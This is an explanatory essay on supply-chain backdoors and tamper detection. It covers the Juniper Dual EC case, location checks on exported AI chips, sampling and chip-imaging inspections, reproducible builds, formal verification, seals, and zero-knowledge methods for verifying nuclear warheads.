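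Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found "unauthorized code". Its first repair restored its old *Q*, and it promised to remove Dual EC altogether only after the researchers' results reached the press. To confirm their analysis, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the firewalls, installed a constant of their own and decrypted its connections using only recorded traffic.

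Nobody outside Juniper has established whether anyone knew the *d* that went with its original constant. If nobody knew it, the product had a backdoor that nobody could use until the intruders changed the constant. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders were Chinese and that Juniper had adopted Dual EC to satisfy the Pentagon, but Juniper has not published a full account.

If someone did hold the original key, guarding it perfectly would have made no difference, because the intruder replaced the constant it matched. Checkoway and colleagues also stress how little the intruder had to change. Adding a backdoor to software that has none usually takes extensive changes that a reviewer might notice, but this one needed only a new constant and a matching change to a self-test.

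Rivals have also compromised wiretapping systems. American law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen in. In 2024 investigators discovered that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several American phone companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China could use a list of wiretaps to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

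Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against overrides than Juniper, because the hackers could have stolen call records from a network with no wiretap system. A more direct example comes from Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and used it to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

### Location checks in AI chips

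On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and told it to explain the "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they should never have them, because a kill switch would help hackers and hostile states.

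China had other reasons to raise the matter, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But its question was reasonable, and Nvidia could not settle it with a denial, because a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors and a buyer has no practical way to confirm what all of them do.

The American proposal that alarmed China is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 9 December 2026 the proposal was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according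 to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The defence bill also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

The committee's version gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, meaning a reliable way to check whether they had gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism need not be able to switch the chips off, or even involve the chips themselves, since inspections of the buyer's premises would count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections, which would give a cheating buyer time to move chips. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, and the department could meet it by making the visits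 unannounced.

The most demanding option is for the chip to answer a signal from a trusted computer. The computer sends a random number, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside it, and the computer measures the delay. The signal must travel both ways and cannot exceed the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* kilometres away. If the computer is in Singapore, a reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 17 milliseconds. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds is within 750 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler could only lengthen the delay, which would make the chip seem farther away. The check would fail, though, if someone extracted the key and used it in another device near the computer.

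Developers have demonstrated a delay-based check on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", as summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

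### Aircraft that depend on their maker

When the United States briefly stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians and commentators began to wonder whether it could also ground their F-35 fighters. The Pentagon said that the F-35 had no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said there was no indication that anyone could control it remotely. Portugal's defence minister still cited American unpredictability as a reason to hesitate about buying it.

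Nobody has produced evidence that the F-35 has a kill switch, and the United States may not need one. The aircraft depends on American spare parts, software updates and regular revisions to the data files that help it recognize enemy radars. Without these it could still take off, but it would become less capable, and eventually fewer aircraft would be fit to fly. This kind of control works slowly and can be incomplete. The United States cut off parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some flying for decades with parts that it smuggled in or took from its other F-14s. The F-35 relies far more on software, so a cut-off would probably affect its owners sooner.

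An ally that depends on the maker for supplies is less exposed to a sudden shutdown by a hostile state than one whose aircraft have a kill switch. A hostile state that broke into the maker's network might corrupt an update or delay deliveries, but it could not ground every aircraft at the same time unless the aircraft accepted such a command.

### When an override is worth the risk

An override can stop thieves from using what they steal. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that the machines were useless when they reached Chechnya because the dealer had locked them remotely. A government might want the same power over stolen missiles, diverted AI chips, or chips that a state was using to break the limits set by a treaty. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip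 Security Act, argues that location checks on chips would let the United States approve more exports, because it could sell widely and still prevent smuggling.

Theft usually affects a few devices, while a captured override may affect all of them. Suppose a maker has sold a million chips and smugglers divert 10,000 a year. An off switch could stop those 10,000, but a rival who captured it could stop the million. If disabling a legitimate chip does as much harm as leaving a smuggled one running, the switch is worth having only if the yearly chance of capture is below 1 per cent. The real threshold is probably lower, because a rival would save the switch for a war, when losing the chips would do the most harm.

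The maker could instead design chips to stop working unless they receive fresh permission every month. A smuggled chip would then stop without anyone sending it a command. But a legitimate chip would also stop if a rival blocked the permissions for long enough, or if the maker's government fell out with the buyer's and had them withheld. A weapon that relied on such chips would be less likely to work without authorisation ("never"), but also less likely to work when its owner needed it ("always"), and a foreign government could decide whether it worked.

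A rival who captured a location check could do less damage than one who captured a remote disabling mechanism. The rival could learn where chips are, which matters for a secret military data centre, or make smuggled chips appear to be where they belong, but could not turn anything off. The case for location checks is therefore much stronger than for remote disabling, provided the mechanism can only report location. The buyer would have to trust the maker on that or find a way to test it.

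## How to test whether a system has been tampered with

The US armed forces test their nuclear missiles by picking deployed ones at random and firing them with instruments in place of the nuclear explosive. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes the rules for these tests, which US Strategic Command wrote in 2020 and released after a freedom of information request. Where possible, each test begins with a practice launch order, so it covers the communication links and the crew as well as the missile. The results help to estimate the weapon's reliability, which the rules define as the chance that the warhead will detonate where it should, "excluding the effects of enemy action".

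Planners account separately for an enemy that bombs the missile's base or tries to shoot the missile down. But the formula Hayes quotes has no term for a missile that an enemy altered years earlier. Such a missile might pass every test, because a saboteur who knows the test conditions will choose a trigger that the tests never include.

Volkswagen deceived its regulators by selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. The cars passed for years, until researchers at West Virginia University drove some of them on ordinary roads, as their owners did, and measured up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Nobody can test a nuclear weapon in real use, so an owner who suspects tampering has to look inside the device and compare it with what the designers intended.

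### Opening a sample

An owner can sometimes look inside a system without damaging it. The NSA used an X-ray machine to find the first of the Soviet bugs in the typewriters of the US embassy in Moscow. But inspecting a microchip in full detail usually destroys it, so the owner can inspect only a sample of the chips and has to infer from it whether the rest have been tampered with.

Suppose the owner has *N* units, a rival has altered *D* of them, and the owner opens *n* at random. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* units out of *N*. Of these choices, C(*N* − *D*, *n*) contain only untouched units, so the chance of missing every altered unit is

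C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

If two of ten units have been altered and the owner inspects three at random, there are 120 ways to choose the three, and 56 of them include neither altered unit. The owner would therefore miss the tampering 47 per cent of the time.

If ten of 1,000 units have been altered, an owner who opens 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. To be 95 per cent sure, the owner would have to open about 260, over a quarter of the stock. If only one unit is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of units opened, *n*/*N*. Opening 100 units would then find it one time in ten, and 95 per cent confidence would mean destroying 950.

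Sampling therefore works best against a saboteur who alters everything. If someone changes the master design at a factory, every chip in the batch carries the change, and the owner needs to open only one, provided the inspector can recognize it. Sampling works badly when the saboteur alters only a few chosen units, as the Soviet Union did with the typewriters in Moscow, though this takes more effort because someone has to make sure those units reach the right place.

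The same arithmetic applies to missile tests. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles. If a rival had sabotaged ten of them and the Air Force fired four a year, the chance of picking at least one sabotaged missile would be about 10 per cent a year. Even then, the Air Force would discover the sabotage only if the missile failed in the test and engineers recognized the cause instead of blaming a worn part.

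The formula assumes that the units to inspect are chosen at random, that nobody tampers with the remaining units after the inspection, and that an inspector who opens an altered unit will see the alteration. Researchers in Germany have tested the last assumption on real chips.

### Comparing a chip with its design

A chip contains hundreds of thousands or millions of standard cells, small blocks of transistors that each carry out a simple logical operation. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could find a few wrong cells among the right ones on four chips. The chips came from successive manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28, a measure that roughly describes the smallest structures on a chip.

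In a test described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, researchers looked for differences between finished chips and their design files. They could not alter the finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, changed the design files instead, adding four cells to each chip's design and replacing six. His colleagues did not know what he had changed or where. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and had software compare every cell with the design.

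| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the newest chip. There were also 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells. The team hoped that a clean room, a better microscope and better software would let it find the changes it had missed.

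In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images and showed that this hope was only partly justified. Their improved software found every one of the original changes. But when they compared the types of cell with each other, some that do different jobs looked the same from the back. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, and the 40- and 90-nanometre chips had one each. The 65-nanometre chip had none, though one pair came close. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

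A saboteur who swapped only cells within these pairs could get past this kind of inspection. Opening more chips would not help, because the swap would be invisible in all of them. Electron microscopes can also show how the manufacturer has chemically treated the silicon, which might distinguish the cells in some of the pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect this to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. As a cheaper defence, they suggest that the owner work out in advance which cells look alike, so that designers of sensitive chips can avoid using them.

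Both teams assumed that the original design contained no backdoor and that somebody altered it on the way to the factory or at the factory. If a disloyal engineer or a corrupted design program put the backdoor into the design, the chip will match the design. Both teams also looked only for added or swapped cells. Dorschel and colleagues accept that no practical defence would stop a wholly malicious factory, because it has so many other options.

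The method suits some nuclear equipment better than it suits AI. The processors in AI data centres have far smaller structures, and many more of them, than the 28-nanometre chips that factories began selling around 2011. Sandia's factory has made warhead chips with structures several times larger than those on the 90-nanometre chip.

### Comparing a program with its source code

An owner can check a program for tampering by compiling its source code again and comparing the result with the program the supplier delivered. The two files usually differ even when nobody has tampered with them, because compilers record the date or process files in a different order. Programmers can remove these accidental differences by making builds reproducible, so that anyone using the same source code and tools gets an identical file. The volunteers who produce Debian, a free operating system, can now do this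 for more than nine-tenths of its packages.

Building a program from the same source code on separate machines and comparing the results would have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, because a second machine working from the clean source would have produced a different program. An intruder can still escape detection by compromising every machine used in the comparison, but this becomes harder as more independent people take part.

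Matching files show only that the program came from the published source code. In 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems. A contributor had hidden it in the project's released source code package after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Everyone who compiled that package would have got the same program with the same backdoor, so comparing their copies would not have exposed it.

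Reproducible builds also fail if everybody uses the same compiler and that compiler contains hidden changes like Ken Thompson's. In 2005 the American computer scientist David Wheeler published a way to check for this, called diverse double-compiling, which needs a second compiler from an independent source.

Call the suspect compiler A and the independent one T. The owner has the source code from which A supposedly came.

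1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result is a new compiler, B. Its machine instructions differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
2. Use B to compile the same source code again. The result is a third compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A has not been tampered with and compiled itself, A and C should be identical. B behaves as the source code specifies A should, so it turns the same source code into the same file. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, C will differ from A because those changes are not in the source code.

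Wheeler showed that the method catches a deliberately altered compiler. A version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, passed the test. In one early trial the files failed to match because of ordinary bugs, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of sabotage. T doesn't have to be completely trustworthy, because a saboteur could defeat the method only by giving T a hidden change that also recognizes A's source code and corrupts the result in the same way. But somebody still has to read the source code, and nobody who could have read XZ's code noticed its backdoor.

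### Proving what a program will do

Formal verification relies on a mathematical proof, rather than a person reading the code, to show that a program does what a written specification says. A computer checks the proof, which covers every possible input, including a saboteur's trigger that testers might never try. If the login program contained a second password and the specification allowed only one, the proof would fail.

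In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, completed such a proof for seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and, among other things, keeps programs from interfering with each other. The work took about 20 person-years and some 200,000 lines of proof, and it uncovered more than 140 faults in the code. Because of the effort involved, only small programs were worth proving, but a proved kernel can confine larger, unproved programs.

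The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried this in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its hired attackers easily took control of a small drone before engineers rebuilt its software. Boeing and its partners then put seL4 into the Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In 2015 the attackers got six weeks and full control of one part of the helicopter's computer, but they could not break into the rest.

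That is impressive evidence that the system can withstand hackers who get into one program and try to reach the others. It is weaker evidence of protection against a saboteur in the supply chain, who could break the assumptions behind the proof. One assumption is that the specification forbids everything the owner wants to forbid. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the startup code and a few hundred lines of hand-written machine instructions were correct. A later proof removed the need to trust the compiler on one family of processors.

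The proof of the kernel still assumes that the processor works as specified. The kernel keeps programs apart by relying on the processor to block certain requests, and Dorschel and colleagues found that swapping a few look-alike cells would be enough to make a processor block nothing. They demonstrated this in a design, without manufacturing the chip. If the owner's processor had been altered this way, the proof would still be mathematically valid, but its assumption about the processor would be false.

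### Seals

After inspecting a device, the owner needs a way to tell whether anyone has opened it since. A seal's only purpose is to show this, so it does not have to be strong.

Roger Johnston, a physicist, ran a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested seals by trying to remove and replace them without leaving signs. In 1997 the team reported on 94 types, plain and electronic, from companies and the government. It had defeated all of them with cheap, simple tools, most of them within minutes. By 2006 it had reported on 244 types, with much the same result. Some of the seals were in use for nuclear safeguards.

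Johnston's testers were experts who could practise on spare seals, as a foreign intelligence service could but many thieves could not. He put much of the blame on how people used seals. Inspectors often checked only that a seal was present and did not know what a skilful attack on that model looked like, so better training would help even with cheap seals. He also proposed seals that hold secret information and erase it when someone opens the container. An intruder who replaced such a seal would have to supply information that no longer existed.

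An intact seal is useful evidence that no careless intruder has opened the container, but it is weaker evidence that a capable state hasn't, because such a state may be able to open it without visibly disturbing the seal.

### How much the United States has checked

An owner can apply these methods only to equipment it knows it has. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains American warheads, runs a programme against sabotage called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance, which covers weapons from design to retirement. In 2026 NNSA set out a ten-year cyber strategy for the machinery that makes and tests weapon parts and for the information technology on which a weapon's main functions depend.

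The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined six basic practices in *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), such as deciding who is responsible for a risk. It found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had not fully adopted any of them for its production machinery. Three of the seven contractors that run NNSA's sites did not think their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

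GAO's follow-up the next year, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), reported how far NNSA had got in listing its systems. Officials thought the production sites might contain hundreds of thousands of computer-controlled systems, with about 46,000 at the Kansas City plant alone. By May 2023, only the Nevada site had identified the systems behind its most important activity, assessed the risks to each and worked out what to do about them. Los Alamos and another site had each assessed a selected system or component. Such an assessment could take up to a year, so NNSA cannot realistically examine every system this way.

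NNSA also had no estimate of how many information systems its weapons contained, partly because it had not yet settled on a definition. GAO noted, however, that NNSA had detailed information on every component in every weapon. NNSA lacked a list of the components that a hacker might be able to subvert and a realistic description of how a hacker might try.

NNSA has since carried out all nine of GAO's 2022 recommendations. It wrote a strategy for information technology in weapons in September 2023, and a year later it issued new rules requiring contractors to monitor their subcontractors. These improvements concern plans, budgets and responsibilities. Neither GAO's record of them nor NNSA's summary of its new strategy gives the number of systems inspected.

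With so many systems to inspect, the order of inspection matters a great deal. Eames and his colleagues at Sandia model a supply chain and the possible attacks on it, and use game theory to work out where an attacker would do best, so that the owner can put inspectors there. They treat the problem as a game rather than a list of weak points because the attacker may expect this and go elsewhere.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

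The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether new weapons would work in combat, including under cyberattack. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses how well 12 systems would survive enemy action. Six passed, four failed and two passed in part, and the main problem was cyberattack.

Six of the 12 systems passed, compared with 40 of 132, or 30 per cent, over the previous nine years. The higher pass rate may be due to luck, because if the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more out of 12 would pass about one time in eight. The office also reports that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to its cyber testers, so any weakness in those would not have shown up in the results.

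Missile defence is harder to test because it links radars, satellites, interceptors and command centres run by several services. In the year to September 2025, testers attacked some parts separately, including a long-range radar and the network that connects the system. But DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* concludes that nobody has yet rigorously tested the whole system against cyberattack in realistic conditions. Plans for such tests have shrunk because other tests ran late, equipment was busy, or the Missile Defense Agency decided it could not test some parts in their current state. Testing the parts separately can miss an attack that enters through one part and does its damage in another.

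Older audits found similar weaknesses. In 2018 GAO reported that testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems they examined between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and controlled it within a day. In 2022 DOT&E wrote that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to imitate attackers from a capable state. It also reported that fairly simple cyberattacks sent by radio critically disrupted missions in tests during fiscal year 2023. Such attacks can reach equipment that has an antenna but no internet connection.

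The office now has fewer people to do this work because the defense secretary ordered cuts in May 2025, when it was overseeing 173 programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some of them outside their expertise. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach the troops with unrecorded faults.

Even a well-staffed test of this kind checks only whether an attacker could get in, so it cannot rule out that one already has. For example, a tester who fails to break into a radar has learned nothing about whether a rival altered one of its chips before the radar was built.

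### Old equipment that nobody fully understands

Many American warheads date from the 1970s and 1980s, and NNSA officials told GAO that the weapons contain little information technology to attack. Until 2019, the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sent orders to its nuclear forces. A rival can hardly hack such old equipment remotely, and would have had to tamper with its parts decades ago.

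Old equipment is hard to check. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces. He added that he could not "effectively explain" why the system worked so well, because people had built it 50 years earlier in ways that were no longer familiar. Engineers who do not know why a system works are less likely to notice when it has changed. Hayes reports that Strategic Command grades one of its radio links to missile silos by how often it connects, with 99 per cent counting as satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. A link that had been altered but still connected as often would pass this test.

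Old equipment is not completely isolated either. Technicians connect modern testing devices to old warheads, and NNSA counts those devices among the systems it has to protect. When old parts wear out and the original manufacturer has closed, the owner has to buy leftover stock from dealers or have someone make copies, and a rival could tamper with either.

A new system gives rivals a new chance to tamper with it at every stage from design to delivery. The weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may also contain more information technology than existing ones. But designers can make a new system much easier to check. They can avoid circuit cells that look alike, keep the design files for later comparison, insist on reproducible builds and run the rest of the software on a formally verified kernel. Few of these measures are possible for a 40-year-old chip whose designers have retired.

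Replacement therefore makes sense mainly where the new part will be easier to inspect than the old one. Engineers can reduce the risk by replacing one part at a time and running the old and new versions side by side for a few years. Any difference in their behavior would be worth investigating, although a Trojan designed to activate in a war would cause no difference until the war began.

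## Letting a rival inspect a device without learning its secrets

An inspector confirming that a rival is scrapping nuclear warheads cannot take them apart, because their design is secret. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide and reveal little about the warheads they carry. The latest treaty, New START, left out short-range weapons and warheads in storage and expired in February 2026, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. A treaty that covered those weapons would need an instrument that can recognize a warhead without revealing anything else about it.

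The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be sure that the instrument reveals no secrets, since design details could help another state build smaller or more powerful weapons. The inspector must be sure that the result is genuine.

Either side could alter the instrument if left alone with it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that both sides will therefore insist on the "last private inspection", which only one can have. If the host examines the instrument last, the inspector cannot be sure it came back unchanged. Buying ordinary commercial equipment does not help, since Brotz (2019), in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, treats whoever last had sole control of the equipment as its supplier.

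### A green light or a red light

The usual solution is an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and reveals only the result both sides have agreed to share. For example, the two sides might use one to compare each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspector has picked from a deployed missile.

1. The host puts the reference warhead, in a closed container, next to a radiation detector. The detector records how many gamma rays arrive at each energy, a pattern that depends on the warhead's materials and their arrangement. A computer in a sealed box stores the pattern.
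2. The host replaces the reference with a warhead that it has promised to dismantle, and the detector records a second pattern.
3. The computer compares the two patterns and turns on a green light if they are close enough, or a red light if they are not. Neither pattern leaves the box.

The host could hide a switch in the box that turns on the green light whatever the container holds, then present a dummy and keep the real warhead. An inspector who had built the box could hide a second memory in it to copy the pattern. Each side has to rule out the other's trick in equipment designed to hide its measurements from everyone.

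Some prototypes instead check agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. They do not need to store a secret pattern, but Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that the host then knows exactly which deceptions will pass. The host could put just enough plutonium in the container and keep the rest.

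Researchers have worked on information barriers since the late 1980s. One American system used five computers, and a later one ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that, after thirty years, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that a host would allow near a secret weapon and an inspector would also trust.

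### Building several copies and choosing at random

Brotz, an engineer at Sandia, wants the two sides to begin with a complete list of what the instrument may do, so that any other function breaks the agreement. They would then check the circuit diagram against the list, the layout against the diagram, and the finished board against the layout. Simple designs make this easier, because inspectors can examine a simple circuit by eye or X-ray but cannot see what a program will do. The two sides could also each supply some parts and assemble the instrument together. Brotz concedes that many of the tools for these checks are still research projects or do not exist.

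MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos add a random choice. The two sides design the instrument together and make several copies, which the host examines in private. The inspector then picks one copy for the inspection and takes one or more of the others home to dismantle. The host is the last to examine the copies in private, but at that point it does not know which one the inspector will use. The copies taken home have never measured a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

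Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one for the inspection and takes another home. A host that alters all ten is certain to be caught, provided the inspector can recognize the alteration. The host does best by altering five, which gives a 5/10 × 5/9, or 28 per cent, chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one. If the inspector takes five copies home, the host's best chance falls to 10 per cent. The inspector must also guard the copy chosen for the inspection until it is used, which is difficult in the host's building.

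### Older and simpler electronics

Dismantling a copy helps only if the inspector can spot what is wrong with it. Kütt and Glaser therefore built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, mapped its whole circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. Engineers designed the 6502 in the 1970s, when nobody planned to use it for inspections, so they are very unlikely to have built in a backdoor that would defeat one.

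The instrument sorts gamma rays into twelve energy ranges. It compares the measured count in each range, *M*, with the count in the stored pattern, *T*, by adding up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over all twelve. If *T* is 10,000, a measured count of 10,100 adds 1 to the total and a count of 11,000 adds 100. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for passing at 100. They measured a small cobalt-60 source, which stood in for a genuine warhead, 150 times alone and then 150 times with a little caesium-137 nearby. The two sets of totals were clearly different. At the radiation levels they expect in a real inspection, one measurement would take two or three minutes.

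Kütt and Glaser did not test the instrument on plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. Age is also evidence against tampering only for the old parts, and they had to design two new circuit cards to connect the detector. Factories still make the 6502, so a cheat could substitute a new, altered chip. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying the chip or proving its age. Somebody must also check the program, although at about 4,000 bytes it is short enough to read line by line.

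Kowitt and colleagues, at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, used no processor. Their instrument consists of about 500 resistors, transistors and similar parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. It sends pulses of neutrons through an object to a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, absorbs unusually many neutrons at certain energies. The circuit counts neutrons in a window of four millionths of a second, when neutrons at one of these energies arrive, and in a second window for comparison. It discards everything else, and only 15 of its parts carry the full signal.

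The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The gap was six times the measurement error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the samples were flat plates at opposite extremes of enrichment, and the result comes from the two days on which the neutron source ran steadily. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested plutonium or anything shaped like a warhead. They also acknowledge that somebody could insert an altered transistor.

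As a precaution, they suggest that the inspector supply *n* copies of the instrument and that the host destroy all but two while checking them. They put the chance of missing a malicious copy at 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)), or 1 in 45 for ten copies, but this is the chance that two altered copies both survive. An inspector who wants to steal secrets may need only one altered copy, which would survive with probability 2/*n*, or 1 in 5 for ten copies. The host would need 90 copies to reduce that to 1 in 45.

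### Comparing warheads without recording them

An information barrier still measures the secret and then has to protect it. To avoid recording the secret at all, Glaser, Barak and Goldston borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In one illustration, Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and confirms that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. Equal totals show that the bags were equal, but Bob learns almost nothing about how many marbles they held because he doesn't know how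 many were already in the buckets. Alice could try to hide a difference between the bags by preparing one unequal pair, but there is only a one in ten chance that Bob would leave her that pair.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) presents calculations for a version that uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors, and dense parts of the warhead block more of them. Suppose each detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way. The host knows how many neutrons a genuine warhead lets through to each detector. Before the test, it secretly loads each detector with the number needed to bring that count to 1,000.

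| Detector | Secret preload | Genuine warhead lets through | Total | Fake lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Middle | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Right | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

An inspector who sees a total of 1,000 everywhere learns only that the warhead matches the preload. Real totals vary by chance, typically by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a total of 1,200 stands out.

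The size of this variation must not reveal the secret pattern either. If the host could load exactly 700 counts on the left, only the 300 neutrons from the warhead would vary, typically by about 17. In the middle, the 700 neutrons from the warhead would vary by about 26. After many inspections, the inspector could work out the pattern from this difference. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons as well, so that every total varies by the same amount.

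A dishonest host could preload the detectors with the complement of a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which detectors to use with which object, and one of the objects is the trusted reference. With one reference and one fake, the host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance over five rounds. If the host is caught, the totals also reveal something about its warhead, which further discourages cheating.

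Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea experimentally in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A fast neutron turns a droplet into a visible bubble, so the tubes record neutrons without electronics that could be hacked. A row of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead. If the arrangement was genuine, each of the seven detectors should have contained 1,191 bubbles at the end.

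The genuine arrangement passed. The test easily detected three fakes: a mirror image, a row with an extra steel cube and a row with one missing. The fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine object would look at least that unusual in 1.3 per cent of tests, so an inspector keen to avoid false accusations might have accepted the fake. Philippe and colleagues used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

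In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a group at Sandia had already examined the proposal. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it would be useful with any kind of detector. But they pointed out that matching totals prove only that the objects are identical, and all of the objects could be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs a reference that is certainly a warhead. Taking one from a deployed missile seems a good solution, since a state that armed its missiles with dummies would weaken its own deterrent. But the reference has to be present at every inspection, so someone trustworthy has to guard it between inspections.

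Marleau and colleagues also found that an honest host could leak its secrets by accident. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, the outlines of its parts appear in the totals. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspector sees the whole preload, which is a negative image of the secret pattern. Computers exchanging numbers can quickly repeat a test to be sure of the result, but each neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours.

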